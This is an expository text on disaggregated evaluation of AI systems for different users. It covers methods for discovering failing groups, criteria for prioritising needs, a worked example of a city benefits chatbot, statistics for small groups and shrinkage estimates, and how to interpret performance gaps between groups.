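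Some of the groups look worth following up. In one group, associated with men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. A hospital could have doctors check such patients' images while it investigates. But the recorded information didn't clearly explain several of the groups, and when the researchers used a different model to represent the images, the software found groups with different characteristics. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly warns that groups discovered this way may mean little to clinicians.

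Simply asking an AI model what a language model's wrongly answered questions have in common can work fairly well for finding the topics it handles badly. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted test questions by topic and identified the topics on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then checked whether automatic methods could rediscover these topics, with an AI judge rating the match from 1 to 5. When they used GPT-4o in this way, giving it all the wrongly answered questions, it averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the test. An established clustering method never scored above 3.25.

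*ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to look for failures. It found more clusters of failures in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86) and interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. The correlation could also arise because a model that makes more errors gives the software more failures to cluster.

These methods have two limitations for finding out which users a chatbot fails. As Stringham and colleagues point out, nobody can discover a failure that never occurs in the test data. The methods also group questions or images rather than people, so a cluster of short, misspelt questions about rent might come from people with dyslexia, people writing in a second language or people typing on a bus. The evaluator still has to find out which, so the results belong in an exploratory evaluation.

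### Testing only the two extremes

GenderMag reduces the testing required when needs lie along a range. According to Anderson and colleagues, a product that supports the personas Abi and Tim at the same time also supports every problem-solving style between theirs, so the evaluator has to consider only those two personas.

The principle holds when a product that works for two people also works for everyone between them. If the shortest and tallest users can both reach a button comfortably, so can people of medium height. Sometimes testing one extreme is enough. For example, people with good sight can usually read text that is large enough for someone with limited sight.

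Testing only people at the two extremes can fail when they need opposite things and the product has a separate mode for each. Suppose a synthetic voice has two speeds, a very slow one for people who need it and a very fast one for experienced screen-reader users. Both groups are satisfied, but someone who needs an ordinary pace has no suitable setting. A speed slider would solve this, but the evaluator might never discover the problem.

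The principle can also fail when a problem comes from a combination of styles. Five styles with two ends each make 32 combinations, and Abi and Tim are only two of them. Pat, the mixed persona, avoids risk like Abi but learns by tinkering like Tim. An AI file organiser with thorough instructions but no undo button, for example, may stop only Pat. Abi can read the instructions before she starts, and Tim is willing to take the risk, but Pat wants to learn by trying things and is afraid of losing files.

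AI models can fail on a combination of features even when they recognise each one correctly. Konforti and colleagues studied a model that classified faces as male or female. It correctly recognised blond hair and the absence of a big nose, but it misclassified men who had both, a combination that was rare in the data. Testing each feature separately would not have revealed the problem.

The two extremes are a good place to start, provided the evaluator tests both. The three teams in the GenderMag field study did not test both. The evaluator should also add at least one person from the middle of each important range and a few people with mixed characteristics.

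### Criteria for choosing

These methods will produce far more candidate needs and groups than anyone can test. Six criteria can help narrow them down, though each is unreliable in some cases.

A failure is more severe when the person has no other way to do the task. Someone who can type loses a few seconds when a voice assistant doesn't understand them, but someone who can't use their hands may be unable to call for help. The evaluator should therefore rate speech recognition errors by their consequences for a person with the need, given that person's alternatives, rather than give them all one rating.

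The number of people a need affects matters, but ranking by that number alone always puts rare needs last. If 50 rare needs each affect a different 0.2% of users, together they affect 10% of users, yet each ranks below any need that affects 1%. Treviranus makes a similar objection to judging public projects by the size of their impact.

Existing disadvantage is a common reason for testing by race or gender. Choosing groups this way seems right for preventing injustice but wrong for finding out who can't use the product. For example, a speech recogniser in the United States might make most of its errors on British accents, but British residents would be a low priority for testing because they aren't especially disadvantaged.

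Testing only where there is a plausible reason to expect failure keeps the evaluator from chasing chance results, but it would also have missed some real problems. For example, few people would have predicted that Claude Opus would answer science questions poorly for the less educated Iranian user. If a failure is nearly certain, as with an unlabelled button, the developer should fix it before paying anyone to test it.

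Existing data makes a test cheaper, but the people missing from it are often those whom earlier systems excluded. The amount of data is more useful for choosing the kind of test than for deciding whether to test a need. An evaluator with no data can still recruit three people for an exploratory test.

Finally, the people concerned may not want the test. Barocas and colleagues note that a dataset that records who belongs to a group can itself be harmful. Immigrants who fear deportation might want a benefits chatbot to work for them but not want the city to keep a list of testers' immigration status. Others may object to face recognition however well it works, and so not want to help improve it. Members of a group may also disagree, and no organisation can consent for all of them.

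### A rare need and a grave harm

Failures that affect fewer people often harm each of them more. Suppose a city's benefits chatbot misleads 10% of the 12,000 residents who write to it in a second language, and each person misled loses an hour sorting out the mistake. It also misleads half of the 100 residents who have no fixed address, and each person misled loses a monthly payment of $900. In total, the first group loses 1,200 hours and the second loses $45,000. The second failure is worse if an hour is worth $20 ($45,000 to $24,000), but the first is slightly worse if an hour is worth $40 ($48,000 to $45,000).

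It seems odd for the decision to depend on the price of an hour, especially since $900 may be all a person has to live on. The evaluator also doesn't know the failure rates before the test, so any such ranking relies on guesses.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by ranking needs twice, by total harm and by harm per person affected, and testing the top few from each list. Second-language writing would rank high on the first list, and having no fixed address would rank high on the second. Someone still has to decide how many needs to take from each list, but a city council can debate that more easily than a formula that converts hours into rent.

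### How product teams choose

In practice, commercial considerations strongly influence which needs and groups teams test. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies, including product managers, data scientists and designers. Seven of the teams each planned a disaggregated evaluation of their own product in workshops. Each of these teams thought of far more affected people and groups than one evaluation could cover, and they argued more about which to choose than about any other part of the exercise.

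The teams considered how severe the harm seemed, how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity might be, and which customers and markets mattered most. Some struggled to weigh severity against the number of people affected. One participant asked how to compare a very severe problem for a small group with a milder one for a large group, and another suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users affected.

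Convenience sometimes affected which needs and groups teams prioritised. One team gave its highest priority to people who dictate their CVs, partly because it was already working with an accessibility group. Three of the seven teams considered how easy a problem would be to fix. A participant in one of them gave the example of British English, which the team could deal with quickly, though its speakers were unlikely to be getting especially bad results. Concern about publicity could favour a disadvantaged group. For example, one participant ranked speakers of African-American English above British speakers on both harm and potential bad press. But this concern gives less weight to people whose complaints are unlikely to spread on social media.

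Customers and users were sometimes different people. A fraud detection team let the companies that bought its system choose the performance measure, although the people most at risk were those whose payments the system might wrongly flag. Several teams launched products first in the most profitable markets, and one manager worried that this would widen the gap between those markets and the rest.

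Many participants wanted to consult the people affected but had no established way to do so. They relied on their colleagues' experiences instead, and some considered using employees' data. Participants also asked for a company-wide list of groups that every team would have to consider. Such a list would make it harder for teams to skip a group for convenience, but they would still have to adapt the list to their products.

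The sample was small, most of the teams worked on language products, and the workshops were planning exercises, so the study can't show how often companies choose in these ways. It still shows why evaluators should record their reasons for including or leaving out a need. Already having the data may be a good reason, but readers should know if that was why a need was chosen.

### Worked example: a city's benefits chatbot

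Suppose the same city wants to evaluate its chatbot before launch. The chatbot works by text on the city's website, in English and Spanish. It answers questions about housing and food benefits, helps people fill in applications and asks them to upload documents. The city can afford to test eight needs. After consulting EN 301 549, going through an application step by step and talking to caseworkers and residents, it chooses seven:

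| Need | Main reasons for including it | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Use without sight | A fault could block the whole application, and a local blind people's organisation can help with recruitment | Confirmatory |
| Correct answers to questions in Spanish or imperfect English | It affects 12,000 residents, and chatbots often do worse in these cases | Confirmatory |
| Short, plain answers | Many applicants find official language difficult, and misunderstanding a rule can cost them money | Confirmatory, with a short reading test to define the group |
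| Finishing on an old phone with a poor connection | Many applicants have no computer, and a lost form means starting again | Exploratory |
| Use without precise hand movements | Uploading documents may be difficult, and people with this need vary widely | Exploratory |
| Correct answers for people with no fixed address | It affects only about 100 people, but a mistake can cost a month's payment | Exploratory, with caseworkers checking the answers |
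| Knowing what the city will do with personal details | Fear may stop eligible people from applying | Exploratory |

The last need lets the city learn about immigrants' worries without asking anyone's immigration status. The city is leaving the eighth place open until after the first round, when it will ask participants and caseworkers who is still missing and choose the eighth need from their answers.

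Some omissions are easy to justify. The city leaves out speech difficulties because a stammer doesn't affect typing, though it would have to reconsider if it added voice input. An engineer can inspect the pages for flashing images and information that relies on colour, so the city doesn't need a group of testers for either. A preference for a friendlier tone can wait, since people who dislike the tone can still apply.

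The chatbot makes no sound, but it refers difficult cases to a telephone line, so the city has to make sure deaf people can reach staff by text. Because some deaf residents' first language is American Sign Language and they write English as a second language, the city also invites several of them to take part in the test of imperfect English.

Age, gender and ethnicity are missing from the table because they are not needs. The chatbot could still treat people differently based on who they seem to be. The city can check for this without recruiting anyone by sending the same questions under different names.

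Deafblind people are the hardest group to leave out. There may be only a dozen in the city, but a failure could be as serious for them as for people with no fixed address. The city invites one person who uses a braille display to join the test of use without sight, but one person can't represent the rest. Lack of money is the only real reason not to do more, so deafblind people should be considered first for the eighth place.

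The city also leaves residents who have no internet access out of its tests. No improvement to the chatbot would help them, so the city has to keep an office open where they can apply in person.

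## Small groups and people who fit no group

A city with a dozen deafblind residents can't precisely measure how well an AI system works for them, however carefully it runs the test. Statisticians have several methods for dealing with small samples, each with its own assumptions. Some people present a harder problem because they are so unusual that nobody else's results are a good guide to theirs.

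### How uncertain a small group's score is

If a system works for a share p of a group, and an evaluator tests n randomly chosen members once each, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 25 people and a true success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 16 points. If 20 of the 25 people succeed, the true rate is probably between about 61% and 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

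The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a system works for all six members of a group, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a system that works for only 61% of people has a 5% chance of producing the same result. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing people from the sample, also gives a margin of zero, because every redrawn sample contains six successes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns against using the bootstrap on extremely small samples.

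Groups as small as six occur in practice. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the test set by age, gender and race gave 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten members and nearly half had fewer than 25.

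A measure of accuracy may depend on only a few members of a group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of which hospital patients would die, in 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients. The median group had five deaths, so one patient could change the share of deaths the model predicted by 20 percentage points. The paper's main comparison includes only groups of at least 100 patients, which excludes more than half of the groups.

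Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. For the usual standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number needed in each group is about:

7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900 people per group. If one group is 2% of users, a random sample would need about 45,000 people to include 900 of them. If the evaluator compared the small group with all the other users in the sample, about 500 members would be enough, which would take a sample of about 25,000. With 25 people in each group, the smallest fall the test would reliably detect is from 85% to about 50%.

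A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group therefore means very little. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in how often the system missed patients who needed care, but they concluded that the samples were too small to tell and warned against treating the result as evidence of equal performance.

### False alarms

Small samples also produce differences that aren't real. If an evaluator tests 20 groups that do not differ, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. She can bring this back to 5% by testing each group at the 0.25% level, but detecting the fall from 85% to 80% then takes about 1,700 people per group instead of 900.

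Newer methods build sampling error into the measure. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a standard approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on such tests with metrics that account for whether sampling noise could explain a group's disparity. This is better than treating every gap as real, but a small group's gap must be larger to count as significant. Suppose everyone else's success rate is 85%. A group of 2,500 people would differ significantly if it scored below about 84%, while a group of 25 would have to score below about 71%. If a developer acts only on significant gaps, small groups have to be served much worse before the developer responds.

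Some false alarms are not due to chance. Auditors often call a result intersectional if people with two characteristics fare worse than people with either one. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that two separate effects can meet this criterion just by adding up. In the paper's example, a language model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases, which puts her five points from the reference person (√(3² + 4²)), further than either effect alone would.

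They tested the criterion on 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 subgroups and no special effect for any combination. The criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset. Their method, which compares each subgroup with the sum of the separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. But when the answers were whole numbers on a questionnaire scale, their method wrongly flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of datasets.

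An evaluator concerned with coverage should still consider the subgroups that the new method doesn't flag. If a chatbot's success rate falls by 20 points for people who write in a second language and by another 20 for people who use a screen reader, someone in both groups faces a fall of 40 points, even if the combination has no additional effect. That person may be unable to use the chatbot.

### Why measured disparities are too large

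Noise also exaggerates the spread between groups. Suppose an evaluator tests 5,000 people, 50 from each of 100 groups, and the system works for 80% of the people in every group. By chance, the groups' scores will typically differ from 80% by about 6 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 28 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six measures of disparity they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. For the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, the size of the bias is easy to calculate:

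expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

To correct the measured variance between groups for sampling noise, an evaluator can estimate the sampling variance of each group's score and subtract the average. If she uses the bootstrap to get a margin of error, she has to subtract nearly twice as much, because resampling people adds more noise. In 1,000 simulations of equally served groups, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance, while intervals corrected for both sources of noise contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, the corrected intervals contained it 93–95% of the time.

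The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how many of the high earners it identified in each racial and age group. The oldest age group was only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected results showed a clear difference in performance between groups, but after the correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that the model performed equally well for all of them.

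If an evaluator divides the same test participants into 40 language groups or 15 age groups, the language groups will look more unequal even if the true spread is the same, because they are smaller. For the same reason, a report with many narrowly defined needs will look worse than one with a few broad groups.

However, the correction gives only one number for the overall spread, so it can't show which groups a system serves badly. It also works poorly for the smallest groups. The usual estimate of sampling variance is zero for a group of one, whatever that person's result, so the correction subtracts nothing where the noise is greatest.

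### Recruiting more people and testing them more often

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of users would give. If 2% of users use a screen reader, an evaluator would have to test about 45,000 random users to include 900 of them. With oversampling, she recruits 900 people who use a screen reader and 900 who don't. To get the aggregate score, she then has to weight the screen-reader users back down to 2%. If screen-reader users score 80% and the others score 85%, the weighted mean is 84.9%, while the raw mean of her sample is 82.5%.

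Oversampling depends on finding members of the group who are typical of it. Members of a blind people's organisation, for example, may be more experienced with screen readers than other blind people, and recruiting more of them won't fix this. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew samples from chatbot responses that users had rated, making responses the users had rejected about twice as likely to appear. The estimates of satisfaction stayed too low as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

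Several auditors can also combine their results on the same language model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a way to do this that protects against a participant who colludes with the developer and sends invented numbers.

If an evaluator has only 25 people, she can test each of them more than once. Suppose each person makes 20 attempts and the average success rate is 80%. If everyone has the same chance of success, the margin of error falls from 16 points with one attempt each to 3.5. If individual success rates vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, it falls only to 12. If the system always works for some people and never for others, it stays at 16, because repeats give no new information about the group. Repeats are much better for finding out how well the system works for each of the 25 than for estimating the success rate among everyone like them.

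Evaluators can easily mistake repeated samples from one person for samples from different people. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the best-known test of speech recognition by race, which used 4,282 matched snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged the error rates for each speaker, that evidence disappeared, though the separate effects remained. If the error rates of two snippets from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.3, for example, the 4,282 snippets provide about as much information about a group's average as 330 snippets from different people.

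### Borrowing information from other groups

When no more people are available, a statistical model can use the results of other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Herlihy and colleagues call their version structured regression. In simplified form:

estimated score = baseline + effect of age + effect of race + effect of gender + adjustment for this exact group

The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 comes mostly from other Hispanic people, other women and other people over 80. The model can also include explanatory factors such as the length of a recording. A penalty pushes each effect and adjustment towards zero unless the data strongly support it. With no penalty, each group gets its own raw score, and with a very large one, all groups get the same score. The researchers chose the penalty that gave the best predictions on data they had held back.

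The method was tested by repeatedly drawing 5,000 hospital admissions from a set of about 74,000 and comparing each estimate with the score in the full set. The estimates were much more accurate than raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older, simpler methods did about as well. But the margins of error shrank by at most 20%, so the evaluator gets a better estimate but can't be much more certain of it.

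The method assumes that a group's result is mostly the sum of the separate effects of the characteristics that define it. The last term allows for exceptions, but a group of six people rarely provides enough evidence to outweigh the penalty on that term.

Kawano and colleagues estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of question from about 27 graded answers per type. Raw scores had a typical error of 8.2 points, which the best version of their method reduced to 5.9. Most of the improvement came from using extra information, such as how many earlier models had answered each question correctly. Pulling small groups' scores towards a common average helped very little on its own. In a test on users, the extra information might be an AI judge's rating of every conversation, which would help less if its ratings were less accurate for people who write unusually.

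### When borrowing hides a failure

Many of these models combine a group's own score with a prediction based on the other groups:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × prediction

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

In words, the smaller the group, the less its own score counts. Suppose the prediction for every group is 85%, and the model has learnt from larger groups that true rates usually differ from the prediction by about 5 points. With a typical sampling variance of 0.16 / n, a group of 25 gets a weight of 0.28 on its own score. These are the results for three made-up groups:

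| Group | True success rate | Successes in the test | Raw score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a tremor | 80% | 16 of 25 | 64% | 79% |
| People who use a braille display | 40% | 10 of 25 | 40% | 72% |
| People who control a computer with their eyes | 0% | 0 of 2 | 0% | 82% |

By chance, the test results for people with a tremor were worse than they should have been, and the model corrected this almost perfectly. For the other two groups, the raw scores were right, but the model replaced them with much more reassuring estimates. The model is built on the assumption that these groups resemble the rest, and two people can't provide enough evidence to override it.

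The same problem can make a method look better in tests than it is. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compared two methods on simulated school test results. The first pulled estimates for small groups heavily towards the average, and the second did so more selectively. In groups of three or fewer pupils, the first method's average error was 8 points, against 22 for the second. But the simulation had placed these groups' true scores near the average, so the first method was bound to do well. In groups of more than 30, where true scores varied more, the second method had the lower error, at 5.2 points against 6.4. *SureMap* (2024), which borrows information from other evaluations as well as other groups, similarly found that an older method did much worse in cases far from the centre, while its own method did not.

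Borrowing from other groups helps an unusual person when whatever makes her unusual either doesn't affect the task or affects other groups in the model in the same way. Someone with a rare form of arthritis, for example, may have the same trouble with a small button as people with more common forms. Borrowing can hide her problem when its cause is specific to her group, as might happen if only braille displays garble the chatbot's tables. An evaluator can't always tell which case applies, so she should publish the raw counts beside the estimates. A reader who sees "0 of 2" beside an estimate of 82% then has reason to ask what happened to those two people.

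### People unlike anyone in the sample

Treviranus makes a stronger objection, that for some people no sample of "people like them" exists. In an August 2026 podcast (This is HCD, *Dr. Jutta Treviranus*, 2026), she says that the only thing disabled people have in common in the data is their distance from the average. Even among blind people, those blind from birth have very different needs from those who lost their sight later. The AI Now Institute (2019) adds that people with the "same" disability have very different experiences depending on race, class and gender. If Treviranus is right, recruiting 900 people from a category gives a precise answer about a category that doesn't really describe its members.

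Treviranus's main evidence is a test of software for self-driving vehicles. A friend of hers crosses intersections by pushing her own wheelchair backwards, which is quick but looks erratic. Every model Treviranus tested would have driven on and run the friend over. After the developers added more data about people in wheelchairs, the models made the same decision with greater confidence, because the wheelchairs in the data moved forwards.

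The story is plausible but hard to check. She doesn't name the models or give their number, and she dates the test to 2013 in the podcast but to 2015 in an earlier talk. (Treviranus, in *We Count*, also describes an experiment in which her team removed many typical examples from training data so that a model had to attend to unusual ones. She reports that such systems adapt better, without giving figures.)

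Her view has influenced a national standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The voluntary standard, whose technical committee she chaired, defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people whose data is unusual or far from the average. It distinguishes this harm from biased data, because the harm remains even when the data represents people in proportion to their numbers.

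When a model's training data matches the real proportions of a population, predicting the most common behavior is correct. Suppose one wheelchair user in 1,000 crosses the road backwards, and a model predicts direction only from the presence of a wheelchair. Its best prediction is "forwards", with 99.9% confidence. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only make the 99.9% estimate more precise.

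Different training data might have prevented the failure in the wheelchair test. According to Treviranus, the developers added more examples of people in wheelchairs, but they could have added more examples of people moving backwards if someone had told them to. A model that predicted direction from how the person had moved in the previous second might not have needed any examples of wheelchairs moving backwards.

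The standard also goes too far in calling statistical reasoning "inaccurate or wrong" for people who aren't average. Hardly anyone is average on many dimensions at once, so that would make statistical reasoning wrong for nearly everyone. Being unusual matters only when it affects the task. For example, Treviranus's friend may be very hard for a car to predict but easy for a speech recogniser to understand.

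The best evidence against the strongest form of the objection comes from the 2025 competition on dysarthric speech, in which training on some speakers' recordings greatly helped others who were not in the training data. But some speakers, the ones Treviranus is talking about, still got very poor transcripts.

An evaluator can also treat unusual people as a group. *Centering the Margins* (2023) used software to identify statistical outliers, by demographics and by text, in a test of systems that detect toxic comments. Comparing the outliers with everyone else consistently helped show where performance differed. This method can show that a system works less well for unusual people in general, but not whether it will work for a particular one of them.

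### Consent and an equivalent alternative

The Canadian standard's remedy doesn't require measuring anyone. Under clause 11.2.6, organisations must have disabled people's informed consent and understanding, and give them access to an equivalent alternative, before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions. The alternative must be similar in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. For example, a blind student could refuse exam software that tracks eye movements and have a human invigilator instead, without penalty.

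This remedy has the great advantage of working for a single person, who doesn't have to show that the system fails people like her, or even say who those people are. It also gives organisations a reason to find out whom their systems fail, since every refusal takes up staff time.

Offering people a choice between the AI system and a human also has limits. To give informed consent, a person needs some idea of how well the system will work for her, which nobody knows. She may also never learn that a decision was wrong, for instance if an employer rejects her without an interview. The human alternative needs testing too, because a caseworker can also misjudge someone unlike anyone he has met. The standard tries to address this by requiring people with expertise in disabled people's needs, but they may be scarce. The alternative can also be much slower, and a telephone line with a 40-minute wait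 is not equivalent to a chatbot that answers at once.

Consent also doesn't help in Treviranus's own example, because a pedestrian can't opt out of the cars at an intersection. The only protection is a car that stops for things it doesn't recognise. Consent suits services that people apply for or use, such as benefits, exams and job applications.

An evaluator should also count the people who opt out, since a system's average score rises when the users it serves worst leave it.

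### What one person's experience can add

Treviranus complains that organisations dismiss harms to outliers as anecdotal or statistically insignificant. In response, inclusivedesign.ca, a guidance site from her centre, recommends collecting individual reports of harm in an incident database alongside the statistics. In one of its examples, several students at a college report errors in captions, and nobody notices the pattern if staff treat each report as one student's problem.

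A complaint can reveal a failure that no test covers, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the failure is, because people who can't operate the chatbot may also be unable to find the complaint form. A complaint is most useful when it leads to a test. If a chatbot normally fails on 5% of requests, a single failure could easily be chance. But when an engineer repeats the same request five times and it fails every time, chance is a very unlikely explanation (about 3 in 10 million if the attempts are independent).

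A case study shows what a failure led to. An evaluator who spends an afternoon with one applicant may learn that he gave up on the form at the third upload and has since paid a neighbour to fill it in. A score would count this as one failure, or as no failure if the neighbour succeeded.

A person deciding whether to rely on a system gets the best evidence by trying it on her own tasks, preferably switching between it and the other option in random order, and recording the results. If the system fails her badly, this takes far less data to show than a comparison of groups would. Suppose it works 80% of the time for most people but fails on four of her first five attempts. If it worked 80% of the time for her too, the chance of a result at least that bad would be less than 1%. An organisation that ran the same trial with 1,000 people would expect about seven such results by luck alone, so it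 should ask the people who get them to repeat the trial.

Twenty successes in a row would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a system that worked for her 86% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing them. The trial would need to be repeated after a model update or a change in her condition.

When an organisation considers AI as an accommodation, such as automatic sign language interpretation, the Canadian standard requires it to assess possible inequities together with the person who will use it. For example, a deaf employee could try the software in a few ordinary meetings before agreeing to it, and keep the right to a human interpreter for a disciplinary hearing, where he might lose his job over one mistranslated sentence.

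## What a difference between groups does and does not show

Even when a gap between two groups is too large to be chance, the scores alone don't show its cause. The system may give one group worse results on identical tasks, or the two groups may have different tasks.

### Easy and hard cases

Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, whoever the user is. In group A, 80% of the cases are easy, while in group B only 40% are. The scores are:

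A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

An evaluator can check whether the different mixes explain the 10-point gap by reweighting the results as if 60% of each group's cases were easy. Both groups then score 85%. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the score, so its effect looks like an effect of group membership.

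The same two scores could have another cause. Suppose 60% of cases are easy in both groups, and the system gets 100% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones right for group A, but only 90% and 65% for group B. The overall scores are again 90% and 80%, but reweighting doesn't change them because both groups already have the same mix of easy and hard cases. The developer would have to find out why the system does worse on group B's cases when they are equally difficult.

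Equal scores can also mislead. Suppose that, with the original mixes, the system gets 90% of easy cases and 65% of hard cases right for A, and 97% of easy cases and 77% of hard cases right for B. Its overall score is 85% for both groups, although it works better for B on both easy and hard cases.

Adjusting for a confounder can expose a problem as well as explain one away. Barocas and colleagues cite a study of software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave different risk scores to Black and white patients whose health was comparable. A difference in enrolment alone might have reflected a difference in health, so comparing similar patients gave much stronger evidence of a problem.

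### Why the best possible predictor can have a gap

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gap between groups can remain even when nobody could build a better model from the same information. The paper covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. Its best possible predictor gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the inputs (the information the model receives). This predictor still makes errors, because the inputs are rarely enough to know the outcome for certain.

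Suppose 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 70% of patients with vague symptoms have the disease. The most accurate prediction is "disease" for everyone, which is right at those same rates. If vague symptoms are more common in group B, the scores could be 90% for group A and 80% for group B, as before, however much data the developer collects.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how groups may differ. The inputs cause the outcome in some diagrams, as smoking causes cancer, and result from it in others, as symptoms result from a disease. Group membership is associated with the inputs or the outcome through something unrecorded, such as exposure to pollution, and is not itself a cause in these diagrams.

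The table gives the four basic patterns, with invented examples. The researchers considered adjusting for the inputs, the true outcome and the predicted risk. The last column shows which of these adjustments remove the gap if the model is the best possible one that doesn't know people's groups.

| Pattern | Example | Adjustments that remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs differ, but the same inputs mean the same risk | One group smokes more, and smoking is equally dangerous in both | Inputs or predicted risk |
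| Outcome shift: the inputs are alike, but the risks differ | Both groups smoke equally, but one breathes more pollution, which nobody recorded | None of the three |
| Label shift: the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same | Flu is more common in one group, with the same symptoms | True outcome |
| Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common but looks different | Heart attacks are equally common but cause different symptoms | None of the three |

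Groups can also differ in two of these ways at once. If a model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for each group, adjusting for predicted risk removes the gap in every pattern. The scores then differ only because the groups have different mixes of predicted risk, such as when one group has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Even the best possible predictor can score differently for different groups in all of these patterns, so equal scores are unreliable evidence of fairness. If the best achievable scores are 90% for group A and 80% for group B, a developer can equalise them only by making worse predictions for group A, which is known as levelling down.

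However, the best possible score depends on what information the model receives. A blood test might make the patients with vague symptoms easy to diagnose. The gap is then a good reason to offer the test, even though it is not evidence that the model was badly built.

The argument also depends on accurate prediction serving the goal of fairness and on the recorded outcomes being correct. If doctors overlook a disease more often in group B, a model that reproduces their diagnoses may look equally accurate for both groups. Barocas and colleagues call a disaggregated evaluation meaningless if the labels are wrong and nobody can identify how.

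### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing weighted results alongside the ordinary ones. To examine group B, the evaluator weights every person in the test by the probability that someone with the same inputs belongs to B.

In the example of easy and hard cases, suppose each group has 100 people with one case each. Group B has 40 of the 120 easy cases and 60 of the 80 hard ones, so each easy case gets a weight of 1/3 and each hard case a weight of 3/4. The weighted test then contains the equivalent of 40 easy cases and 60 hard ones, which is B's mix. The score on this test is 80%, the same as B's actual score, so B's mix of cases fully explains why its score is below the overall 85%.

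If B's actual score differs from the weighted one by more than chance would explain, scores still differ by group among people with the same inputs. This comparison is a form of conditional independence test. The evaluator can also weight by predicted risk, to test whether people with the same prediction have the outcome equally often in every group. If 30% of the people in group A with a predicted risk of 30% have a disease, then 30% of the people in group B with that prediction should have it too.

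Weighted evaluation can't distinguish unavoidable errors from errors a better model would avoid. Suppose the system would get 90% of hard cases right if its developer had collected more of them for training. Group B's score would rise from 80% to 92%, and A's from 90% to 94%. There is no unexplained gap in the weighted comparison before or after the change, so it doesn't show that the shortage of hard training cases lowered B's score three times as much as A's.

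Adjusting for very detailed inputs can also make any gap seem explained. A voice recording, for example, may reveal the speaker's dialect. If the inputs nearly always reveal a person's group, people with similar inputs nearly all belong to the same group, and the evaluator is mostly comparing that group with itself.

One response is to compare only the kinds of people who appear in both groups. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this for a model that performs worse in a new place, such as one trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. It splits the decline into a part due to a different mix of people and a part due to different outcomes among similar people. But this comparison gives little information about people unlike anyone in the other group, and they may be the people who matter most when evaluating coverage.

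### Two predictions from census data

Pfohl and colleagues tried weighted evaluation on US Census Bureau survey records from California. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 workers earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict which of about 730,000 people earning less than $30,000 had public health insurance. The true rates varied widely by race and ethnicity. For example, 50% of white workers and 20% of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000.

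In the income task, inputs such as occupation, education and working hours explained much more of the difference in performance between groups than the inputs in the insurance task did. Adding people's race or ethnicity to the income model improved its predictions only slightly, while adding it to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group. Adjusting for the insurance inputs generally did not remove the differences between groups. People with similar records had different chances of being insured depending on their group, so an evaluator would need to look beyond the recorded inputs for the reason.

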